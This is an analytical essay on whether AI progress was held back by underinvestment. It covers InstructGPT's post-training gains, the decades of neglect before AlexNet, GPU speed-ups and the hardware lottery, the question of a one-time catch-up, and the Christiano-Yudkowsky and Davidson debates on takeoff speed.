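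Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a supplied document, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

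InstructGPT's two main stages of extra training took 65 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more work of this kind was then a better use of money than larger models for their customers' language tasks. Much of the comparison relies on the taste of about 40 people, who supplied the training examples and most of the judgments. However, contractors who had not supplied any training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

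A scaling law for loss does not measure most of the improvement from human feedback, because loss reflects how well a model predicts the next token, while human feedback trains it to write an answer that someone wants. This training can also make a model worse at other tasks. The first versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation. OpenAI narrowed the gaps by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the final stage of training, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

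Better prompts are even further outside the calculation, since they don't change the model's parameters. Davidson and colleagues compared such techniques with scale using the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one. They calculated this from other researchers' published results, usually as a lower bound.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost of each answer |
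|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 200 times |
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | None |
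| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on some other tests, none on many | None |

Each of these gains applies only to some tasks, so it makes no sense to multiply them together. A calculator improves a model's arithmetic but not its essays, whereas more training compute usually improves both. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought that together the estimates showed the typical size of the benefit. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

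Including post-training reduces the share of the 2020 to 2023 gain that came from scale. If post-training techniques were worth as much to a typical user as ten times the compute, scale's share of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would fall from 59% to 44%. If they were worth 100 times the compute, it would fall to 36%. Both multipliers are assumptions, because the value depends on the task and GPT-3's users could already get some of the benefit in 2020 by putting examples in a prompt.

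Training with human feedback was also possible before companies used it commercially. Researchers had used it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs in 2017, and had applied it to language models by 2019. A company that owned a large language model in 2020 could have tried it for a few per cent of the cost of the main training run. Such a company needed people to work on the problem far more than it needed a larger computing budget.

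## The neglect of neural networks before 2012

Most AI researchers avoided neural networks, the technique behind language models, for much of the half-century before 2012. That year AlexNet won the leading contest for recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin, and within about two years most of the field had changed its mind. If funders had neglected neural networks even when the evidence favoured them, the slow start of language models would look less like an isolated case. The same five questions apply to this episode.

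### Out of favour twice

In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a neural network with one layer of adjustable parameters. In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed that such a network cannot compute some simple functions, including XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A single layer can only divide its inputs with one straight line, and no straight line separates XOR's true cases from its false ones. Extra layers remove this limit, but researchers had no widely known way to train them. Minsky and Papert also objected that computers were too weak for large networks, according to Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)*. Interest in neural networks collapsed after the book appeared.

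Interest in neural networks returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to find how each parameter in every layer should change. Three years later, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network that read handwritten postal codes. Banks later used machines based on this work. According to LeCun, these machines read more than a tenth of American cheques by the late 1990s.

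Neural networks fell out of fashion despite their use in a working product. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes and do well with little data. Most computer vision researchers believed that vision systems had to be designed by hand. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, reports in a prologue added to its 2017 reprint that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

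A few sponsors kept funding neural network research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme under Hinton in 2004 that brought him together with LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others. The US Defense Department's research agency and the Office of Naval Research supported Andrew Ng's group at Stanford, and a Swiss government agency helped fund a group in Lugano. These sponsors spent far less than they could have afforded, but the experiments that mattered were also very cheap.

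### Fast networks on gaming cards

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor multiplies a few pairs of numbers at a time, while a graphics card, designed for video games, multiplies hundreds. Raina, Madhavan and Ng measured the difference in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), with a gaming card that had 240 small cores.

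Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers on the card took about 20 milliseconds, and 99.5% of that time went on copying data to and from the card. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the parameters on the card and sent it training examples in large batches. The table shows how long one layer took to process a million examples.

| Parameters in the layer | Dual-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
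|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 times |
| 4 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 times |

A graphics card made training about ten times faster when each unit was connected to only a small patch of the image. That was still enough to cut the time needed to train a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. Similar networks in papers from around that time had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters. The speed-up grew with the size of the network, so a researcher who tried a graphics card on a small one would have seen much less reason to switch.

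Ng recalls in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* that using graphics chips for AI was controversial when his group presented the idea in 2008. Ian Goodfellow, then an undergraduate, had built the first server for this work in his dorm room.

Raina and colleagues trained their networks without labels, one layer at a time, because most researchers thought that backpropagation alone could not train a deep network. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested that belief in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They used ordinary backpropagation on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. They slightly distorted every training image before each pass, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. Their best network, with 12 million parameters, misread 35 test digits, and one with 1.3 million misread 49.

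The previous record was 39 errors, and an improvement of four could easily be luck. The more important result was that a 1980s method, given enough computation, had matched every more elaborate one. The best network trained for 114.5 hours on one gaming graphics card. The card ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor, which would have needed about six months. Cireşan and colleagues said the slowness of ordinary processors was a large part of the reason nobody had published such an experiment before.

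More records followed quickly. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported 31 errors from several networks combined. The same year the group used graphics cards to run convolutional networks, which, like LeCun's, apply one small filter across a whole image. A 2021 article by the head of the group, Jürgen Schmidhuber, titled *2011*, lists four contests that these networks won between May 2011 and September 2012. In the traffic-sign contest the network misread 0.56% of the signs, against 1.16% for human testers and 1.69% for the closest rival team. Schmidhuber has a strong interest in the credit, but the organisers of such contests scored entries on images that the competitors had not seen.

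Good results on digits, Chinese characters and road signs were therefore public by the summer of 2011, but a sceptic could still doubt that the method would work on ordinary photographs.

### AlexNet

The ImageNet contest tested that. Entrants had about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported a winning error of 15.3% in 2012. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, had an error of 26.2%.

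The winning figure slightly overstates the method's performance, because it comes from averaging seven networks, two of which were first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. One network alone had an error rate of 18.2%, and five averaged together had 16.4%. But the gap to the hand-designed systems is large by any of these figures. On the 2010 version of the test, rival methods had cut the error rate from 28.2% to 25.7% since that year's contest, while AlexNet reached 17.0%.

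AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters, was trained in five to six days on two gaming GPUs with 3 GB of memory each, which sold for about $500 apiece at launch. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* recalls that the robotics researcher Hans Moravec did not expect AI until a graduate student could buy the necessary hardware for $1,000, and cites AlexNet as the case that proved him right.

A version of the network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer fitted on one card, and its error was only 1.2 points higher. In 2010, a group with one or two somewhat weaker cards could have beaten the hand-designed systems by a comfortable margin.

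Such a project was clearly worthwhile by then. Raina and colleagues had shown that large networks were affordable, and Cireşan and colleagues had shown that plain backpropagation could train them. Suppose the project would have cost $200,000, mostly for one student's time. Google reportedly paid $44 million in 2013 for the company that AlexNet's three developers had formed. At that price, the project would have broken even with a chance of success under 0.5%. A funder in 2010 could not have known what Google would pay, but even at a tenth of that price the threshold would have been only about 5%.

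### Data, chips and methods that did not exist yet

The case for underinvestment is much weaker before about 2009. Until then, the labelled image collections in common use held only tens of thousands of pictures, and a network with 60 million parameters would have memorised them. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the "essential missing ingredient" was ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published in 2009.

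The labelled photographs are the clearest example of something a funder could have bought earlier, since people labelled them through an online marketplace for small tasks. Assuming each finished label cost ten cents, labelling the 1.2 million photographs in the contest would have cost $120,000. Their value was less clear in advance, because vision researchers who expected to design their systems by hand had little use for a million examples.

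No plausible budget could have overcome the slowness of chips in 1989. LeCun's network that year took three days to train on a workstation and needed roughly 6 × 10^10 operations. AlexNet needed about 5 × 10^17, some eight million times as many. Training it on the same workstation would have taken about 60,000 years. Even a thousand workstations sharing the work perfectly would have needed about 60 years.

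Until 2007, graphics cards were hard to use for research because calculations had to be expressed as drawing operations. Some researchers did this, and Schmidhuber's reference list includes reports of a 20-fold speed-up for an ordinary network in 2004 and a fourfold speed-up for a shallow convolutional one in 2006. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a language that let people program its cards much like ordinary computers.

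Researchers also lacked some training methods. When backpropagation passes a signal back through many layers, the signal tends to shrink at each one. If every layer halves it, the signal is at 1/512 of its original strength after nine layers, and the earliest layers barely change during training. AlexNet used a simple function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that keeps the signal from fading. On a smaller test, a network with ReLUs learned six times as fast as one with the traditional function. AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off half the units at random during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

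Schmidhuber argues that ReLUs and dropout both helped but that neither was necessary to win contests. His group's 2010 record, set with the older activation function, supports him for small images. If the sixfold difference in training speed also held for photographs, AlexNet would have needed 30 to 36 days to train without ReLUs, which is slow but feasible. The evidence that dropout was necessary is stronger, because Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the network overfitted badly without it.

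### LeCun's network with modern methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated how much of the later progress in neural networks LeCun could have made in 1989. He rebuilt LeCun's original network, which had 9,760 parameters, and trained it on 7,291 digits. He believed the original images were lost, so he used shrunken digits from the MNIST dataset instead. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop. His version made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the 1989 paper.

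Karpathy then changed one thing after another while keeping the network the same size.

| Training | Errors on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods, 7,291 images | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 87 |
| And a modern rule for updating parameters | 72 |
| And shifted copies of the images, with more passes | 43 |
| And dropout and ReLUs, with more passes | 32 |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 images | 54 |
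| All the modern methods, 50,000 images | 24 |

Better methods alone cut the errors by about 60%, and seven times as much data alone cut them by about a third. The two together cut them by about 70%. On a log scale, methods account for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the improvement, depending on which is added first. The split is rough because there were so few errors. Karpathy didn't try a larger network, but he judged that most further progress would have to come from one and that it would have required a bigger computer.

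A 1989 workstation could have run every one of these changes. The modern recipe needed almost four times as much training, which would have lengthened LeCun's run from three days to nearly twelve. In that sense a large gain went unused for decades. A bigger computing budget would not have revealed it, because nobody knew the recipe, but paying more researchers to experiment might have. The extra data was easier to get, and by 1993 Bell Labs was training on 60,000 digits. None of these improvements would have produced a program that recognised photographs.

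### Ideas that suit the hardware

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google, offers a different explanation for the long delay. She argues that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, and can win over a better idea that does not. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through one narrow channel, so they spend most of their time waiting for data when multiplying large grids of numbers. She thinks this explains much of why researchers did not widely accept deep networks until about 2012, though they had most of the necessary methods by 1989.

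Software also discouraged work on neural networks. Until the 1990s AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, languages that suit logical rules, and writing a neural network in them was awkward. By Hooker's account, two publicly funded projects also favoured logic programming: the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from 1985, and Japan's Fifth Generation project. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its defence funding ended.

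Several groups built chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but few customers wanted them, and each new version cost too much. Hooker puts the price of developing a modern chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years. A company could not have earned that back from a few university laboratories. Gamers paid for the hardware that neural networks needed, and AI researchers later used it almost for free. She illustrates the gain with a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, she writes, another team did the same task with four graphics cards and two ordinary cores.

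If Hooker is right, the neglect before 2007 was partly a reasonable response to bad tools. Her account is less persuasive for the years just after CUDA, when most vision researchers still ignored the improved tools. It also doesn't explain who should have built better tools. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay about language research, points out that researchers can influence hardware design, and recommends developing methods for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available. Raina and colleagues did something close to this when they redesigned their training methods to suit a gaming card.

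The argument also applies to language models. The Transformer suits graphics chips better than the networks it replaced did, so part of its success may be due to the chips that companies were already buying.

### The two episodes side by side

| | Image networks before 2012 | Language models before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Idle gain | Top-5 error of 15–18% instead of 26% | Loss about 20–25% lower than GPT-2's, by OpenAI's scaling law |
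| Cost of finding it | About $1,000 of graphics cards, a student's time and a labelled data set | $2 million to $5 million of compute; $6 million to $15 million in all |
| Delay once the ingredients existed | Two to three years | Six to fourteen months |
| Catch-up | Most vision researchers switched within two years | A rival trained a model of similar size in six months; the first run ten times larger came out after 34 months |

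The gains in the table are in different units, so their sizes cannot be compared directly. AlexNet beat systems of another type, which most experts had preferred, while GPT-3 was a far larger version of an existing model. The case for neglect is stronger for images, because a research group could have found the gain with a small grant, yet several years passed before anyone did. AlexNet came 23 years after LeCun's 1989 network, but the necessary chips and data were missing for most of that time.

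Copying AlexNet in 2012 was also cheaper than copying GPT-3 would later be. Any university group could buy two gaming cards, and Krizhevsky and colleagues published their code. A rival to GPT-3 needed millions of dollars and a team that could keep a thousand chips working together. This difference alone could explain why language models spread more slowly at first.

Money was again one of several factors in the progress that followed. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the threefold fall in error between 2012 and 2015 to better hardware, more layers and many technical advances, but do not say how much each contributed.

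### A habit or a selected pair

The two cases of late recognition are not independent, so together they are only limited evidence that AI researchers habitually undervalue scaling up known methods. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three developers, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it trained GPT-3. Ng, who had promoted graphics cards in 2008, went on to lead Google Brain and then the Baidu laboratory behind the 2017 scaling paper. In the second case, people were partly applying what they had learned from the first.

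The two cases were also selected in hindsight. If AI researchers had set aside 200 ideas since 1969 and been right about 198 of them, the other two would still have become famous.

Companies did not neglect scale everywhere. After 2012, AI developers enlarged their biggest training runs faster than a field that habitually ignored larger networks would have.

In both episodes, small experiments understated what a large one would show. Graphics cards sped up large networks far more than small ones, and the Transformer's advantage over older language networks also widened as compute grew, so even a careful researcher with a small budget would have underestimated both. This shared mechanism is better evidence than the mere fact that there were two episodes. It gives some reason to expect the mistake to recur where returns rise with scale, but we can't estimate from it how often.

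Hooker notes that the missing cases are hard to collect because nobody can easily tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. One example is the capsule network, a 2017 design for vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. It may be a good idea that lacks suitable hardware, or a poor idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same doubt about programs that generate text by diffusion, refining a whole passage in steps instead of adding one token at a time, because manufacturers now optimise chips for Transformers.

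## Whether the 2020 to 2023 gains were a one-time catch-up

Some writers think much of the progress in language models between 2020 and 2023 came from catching up on past underinvestment. On this view, developers had spent far less than the technology justified until GPT-3 and then ChatGPT persuaded them to spend more. Closing that gap produced a burst of fast progress, but it can happen only once, so the pace of those years should not last.

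If the gains from 2020 to 2023 were a one-time catch-up, progress should slow once budgets reach a normal level, where developers expect another dollar to earn no more in AI than elsewhere, because budgets can then grow only as fast as expected earnings. Later gains should also cost much more than early ones, because developers have already made the cheap ones.

The earlier split between scale and methods gives a rough estimate of how much progress would slow if spending stopped rising. Effective compute grew about 1,200-fold in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, or 12-fold a year, and higher spending accounted for about 45% of that growth on a log scale. With flat spending, cheaper chips and better methods would have given about fourfold growth a year, so progress would still be fast after the field had caught up. Growth might slow more than this, because new methods are worth more to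 developers who can also afford more compute.

Rising costs are a poorer test of catch-up, since the scaling laws predict them whether or not earlier budgets were too small. Each tenfold increase in spending cuts loss by the same percentage, but it costs an extra $18 million starting from a $2 million run and an extra $4.5 billion starting from a $500 million run.

### What was left idle

People who describe an overhang disagree about what it consisted of. Gwern, writing in about 2021, thought GPT-3 had used up only the overhang within one kind of budget, the few million dollars that a company might give a small computer-science project. In his view, a tenth of the cost of a failed drug, or a thousandth of the cost of a failed fusion reactor, would have paid for something far beyond GPT-3. Nobody had spent that much, which he attributed to a lack of belief in scaling. He also listed overhangs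 that GPT-3 had not touched, including steadily falling chip prices and the savings from compressing a finished model, and thought many were still growing.

On this version, catch-up happens in stages, with a burst of progress each time someone approves a larger class of budget, and the pauses between bursts come from people's decisions. The history since then fits reasonably well. Andy Jones had expected companies to use the room within months, but it took them years, and Gwern judged at GPT-3's second anniversary that his scaling hypothesis was holding up. But this version can explain almost any pace, because fast progress can be put down to developers using the room and slow progress to nobody having approved the next budget yet. It predicts a lasting slowdown only when budgets reach a size that no company or government will exceed.

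In his May 2026 essay for Second Thoughts, Steve Newman applies the catch-up argument to the whole economy rather than to research budgets. He compares AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines. AI had similar advantages before ChatGPT. Chip makers were producing close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, and they could adapt the designs to neural networks and shift factory capacity from other chips. Vast quantities of text already existed in digital form. Most office work had already moved onto computers, where software could take it over. Newman thinks the effect of these advantages may peter out over the next few years.

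None of this implies that anyone made a mistake before 2020. The factories were making things that people wanted, and they became spare capacity for AI only when AI chips became worth more. Newman could be right about a coming slowdown even if every research budget in 2019 was sensible.

His figures for the boom are harder to accept as they stand. He writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, and also that it doubles every seven months. At that pace, it would have grown only about 170-fold in the 52 months to May 2026. The figures could both be right if capacity doubled every four months in 2022 and 2023 and every seven months after that. In that case, part of the slowdown he expects has already happened, though doubling every seven months is still 3.3-fold growth a year.

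Newman's evidence that spare capacity is running out is more persuasive. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a four-year-old AI chip, had been falling as newer chips arrived, but they have recently begun to rise sharply. He also cites a forecast that AI will take most of the world's production of memory chips in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Taking all the rest would then increase AI's supply by only 45%, which is less than four months' growth at the recent pace. This is not a hard limit, because manufacturers can build new factories and engineers can design systems that need less memory. But once AI has taken the rest, growth has to come from making more or better chips rather than diverting them from laptops and phones.

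Newman doesn't expect progress to stop. He thinks AI may make up for the lost growth by designing better chips, generating its own training data and speeding up researchers' work.

### Spending growth fell, but progress did not

Published cost estimates show how quickly developers raised their spending on single training runs.

| Models | Dates | Estimated cost of compute | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
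| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | February 2019 to May 2020 | $4,000 to $2 million | 140 times |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | May 2020 to March 2023 | $2 million to $50 million | 3.1 times |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | March 2023 to July 2025 | $50 million to $500 million | 2.7 times |

The first row probably overstates the growth in spending, because OpenAI may have paid more for GPT-2 than this estimate. Even at the highest published price, $43,000, spending grew 22-fold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The GPT-4 estimate comes from a different source than the others, so the small difference between the last two rows means little.

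Spending on language models went through something like a catch-up, but most of it was over by May 2020. By then the largest language models used as much compute as the largest AI models of any kind. Spending then grew at close to the 2.4-fold yearly rate that Cottier and colleagues found for the largest runs in all of AI since 2016. Most of the increase between GPT-3 and GPT-4 therefore looks like the field's ordinary growth, which was very fast. That growth has continued, and by May 2026 developing a leading model had become "a multi-billion-dollar proposition", according to Second Thoughts.

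Progress in AI capabilities has not slowed. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that the highest score reached by any model rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The faster pace was about 15 points a year in data to December 2025, which implies about 8 points a year earlier. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the faster pace has lasted.

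If the gains of 2020 to 2023 had been a one-time catch-up, progress should have slowed over the next three years. It was faster, so either the catch-up did not end in 2023 or it was never the main cause of the progress. Developers may still be catching up, but a clean test of that would require budgets to level off while everything else continued as before, and budgets have kept growing.

Training methods also changed in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Other developers soon followed. Companies had spent little on this kind of training before, so the first improvements from it may have been unusually cheap. If so, part of the acceleration was a new catch-up that began while the old one was ending. That would give the catch-up claim some support, but it would also suggest that AI research keeps creating new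 opportunities for catch-up.

AI's own contribution to research will make future tests even harder. Newman judges that AI tools were not good enough to make a dramatic difference to research until recently, too late to explain a change in 2024. From 2026 onwards, though, they could hide a slowdown in other sources of progress. Also, a point gained on the index at a high score may not be worth the same as one gained at a low score.

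Cost is just as hard to interpret, because later gains cost more at the frontier but far less for users who wait a year. Newman estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year. He pays Anthropic and OpenAI $200 a month each for their best tools and expects the same abilities to cost $20 a month in a year. He also expects to be spending more by then, because he will want the newest models.

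### Jumps where few people work

The catch-up claim matters most to people who disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued online over whether heavy investment makes progress smooth. Christiano argues that technologies are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them. He predicts that companies will spend enormous sums on every technology that matters for powerful AI, so no easy leaps will remain by the time it arrives.

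His main example is the board game Go. In a second discussion a week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to estimate how big a leap DeepMind had made. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, where a stone is a small head start that evens out a difference in strength. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, so it was barely ahead of the trend. But Christiano estimated that DeepMind's next major version was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on Elo, a rating scale also used for chess. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' progress in five. After allowing for faster hardware and for ratings that programs earned by playing themselves, he guessed that it was about ten years ahead of schedule, twice his first estimate.

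Christiano attributed the leap to a large laboratory taking over from the individual programmers who had built the best earlier programs. He saw no such jumps in translation, image recognition or self-driving cars, where many people work and progress has been "a long slog". He argued that as a field grows, it turns from a series of innovations into an industry, in which each discovery adds less and overall progress becomes easier to predict. He thought deep learning was already going this way, because new methods increasingly improved results no more than a modest increase in model size would. He didn't consider the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 a counterexample, because GPT-3 cost about 100 times as much.

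Christiano also said that a jump in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view. Nothing like that has happened. If the forecast for 2026 is right, the five big technology companies in Wachter and Wachter's study will have raised their combined capital spending about 1.5-fold a year since 2022. Capital spending is not the same as research spending, but it gives an idea of the pace.

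Astral Codex Ten explains his view by imagining a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When its chief executive sets one up, sales leap overnight. A company that cares about profit would not leave out something so obvious, so by the same reasoning AI companies should not miss large gains either. The history of ChatGPT fits this argument poorly, because AI companies did something quite close to going without a sales department. Google had working chatbots but did not offer them to the public, and OpenAI's rules discouraged its own customers from building open-ended ones.

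### Why money may arrive late

Yudkowsky does not trust investors to act early. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he pointed out that share prices were falling because of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property company, several weeks after he had read about its troubles. He said markets had also reacted late to Covid and to bad American mortgages. Far more people can trade shares than can build AI systems, so if even financial markets move late and suddenly, he saw no reason to expect AI investment to be early and smooth.

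Christiano pointed out that the market had dropped 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky replied that a movement of about 2% was close to noise and that he had meant the larger swings in investments closer to Evergrande. His examples may also reflect hindsight bias, because investors are more likely to remember an early worry about a company that then collapsed than a worry that came to nothing.

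His other arguments apply more directly to AI. In his comments in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he accepted that a slightly weaker system usually exists before a powerful one, but the weaker system may not persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger version. InstructGPT came out ten months before ChatGPT and had much of the same ability, but it did not set off a spending boom. He also thought that a decisive system might come from an unusual part of a rich field, where somebody spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million.

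That possibility exposes a weakness in Christiano's rule, because its predictions depend on how one defines a field. In 2019 AI as a whole was heavily funded, but very little of the money went to general language models. The rule would therefore have predicted smooth progress for AI as a whole but a jump for language models. If people can tell which definition mattered only after the jump, they can use the rule to explain jumps but not to forecast them.

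Proof that language models were underfunded before 2020 would slightly help both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's arguments. Christiano could count GPT-3 as a jump of the kind his rule allows, and add that companies now spend so much on language models that another such jump could not happen there. But he would also have to accept that rich companies had overlooked something valuable, even though his forecast depends on such companies promptly funding whatever works. Yudkowsky could cite that oversight as an example of companies failing to fund what works. But a funding gap has no bearing on his separate belief that intelligence may have a threshold, like the point at which a nuclear reaction sustains itself.

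If language models were not underfunded, Christiano could treat GPT-3 as the steady result of rising budgets. But he could no longer use earlier neglect to explain any sudden gains, and Yudkowsky thought that many abilities had seemed to start working at once in GPT-3. A delay of six to fourteen months is also weak evidence for any theory about how advanced AI will arrive.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a nearer-term forecast to disagree about, and discussed Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code. Christiano guessed that its value would quickly reach a level under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he might bet on "literally anything else", because neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two would greatly surprise him. Starting from $10 million in 2021, yearly doubling would have reached $320 million in 2026. Copilot, which was built on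 Codex, may have been earning up to $48 million a year soon after it went on sale in 2022, and Second Thoughts describes coding agents in 2026 as "an enormous moneymaker" behind much of Anthropic's revenue. Yudkowsky would have won the bet, but only because he had ruled out so little. Christiano could reply that spending on AI had also grown faster than he assumed.

### Davidson's model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, Tom Davidson estimated how the remaining room to raise spending would affect the speed of AI progress. He started from the same three sources of effective compute as before (better methods, cheaper compute and higher spending) and split spending on the largest training run into the world's total spending on compute and the share of the world's compute that goes into that run. Total spending can rise only as fast as the chip industry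 can expand, and he assumed that it would double every three years. The share can rise much faster, because a developer only has to buy compute that would otherwise go to someone else. He estimated that the share could still rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that by 2030 only a 10- to 100-fold rise would remain possible.

He assumed that spending follows its old trend until companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic value, and that the share then climbs until it reaches a limit. While it climbs, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year. Once it reaches the limit, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year, which is the slowdown that the catch-up claim predicts. (The report describes the share as growing threefold a year, but the 72% growth rate beside it and the totals both fit a doubling.)

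Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's mental work to being able to do all of it. His best guess was that this would require increasing effective compute 10,000-fold, although he thought anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold was plausible. His growth rates give the following times.

| Room to raise the largest run's share | Years if AI needs 100 times more | Years if AI needs 10,000 times more |
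|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| 10-fold | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 100-fold | 2.9 | 5.7 |

Unused room shortens the wait most for short distances, which a developer can cover before reaching the limit. These times leave out AI's help with research. When Davidson included that help in a fuller simulation, his best-guess settings gave about five years, and the median across many simulations was about three.

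The date of the wake-up therefore matters as much as its size. If companies raise their spending while AI is still far from doing 20% of mental work, they have less room to raise it later, so AI passes through the critical stretch beyond that point more slowly than if they had waited. Davidson's guess for the wake-up was around 2034, which Scott Alexander called "way too conservative" on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. Alexander was not sure that it had happened yet, since AI spending was still nowhere near a wartime effort, and he expected the real process to be gradual. The boom since then supports Christiano's smoother path, and would do so even if budgets before 2020 had been exactly right.

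The boom has also exceeded some of Davidson's assumptions. He expected both total spending on compute and the amount of compute a dollar buys to double about every three years at first, so the compute the world can buy would grow 1.6-fold a year. Newman's seven-month doubling means 3.3-fold growth a year. The comparison is loose because Newman counts only AI capacity, and some of its growth came from factories that had been making other chips. But it suggests that the developers had more room to grow than the share of existing compute alone implied.

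Davidson's model cannot settle the argument with Yudkowsky because it assumes one side of it, namely that ability improves continuously with effective compute and that developers will reach human-level AI by enlarging and refining present methods. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think someone might instead discover a new kind of AI that works much better, in which case the room left in today's budgets would be a poor guide to how fast that AI would improve.
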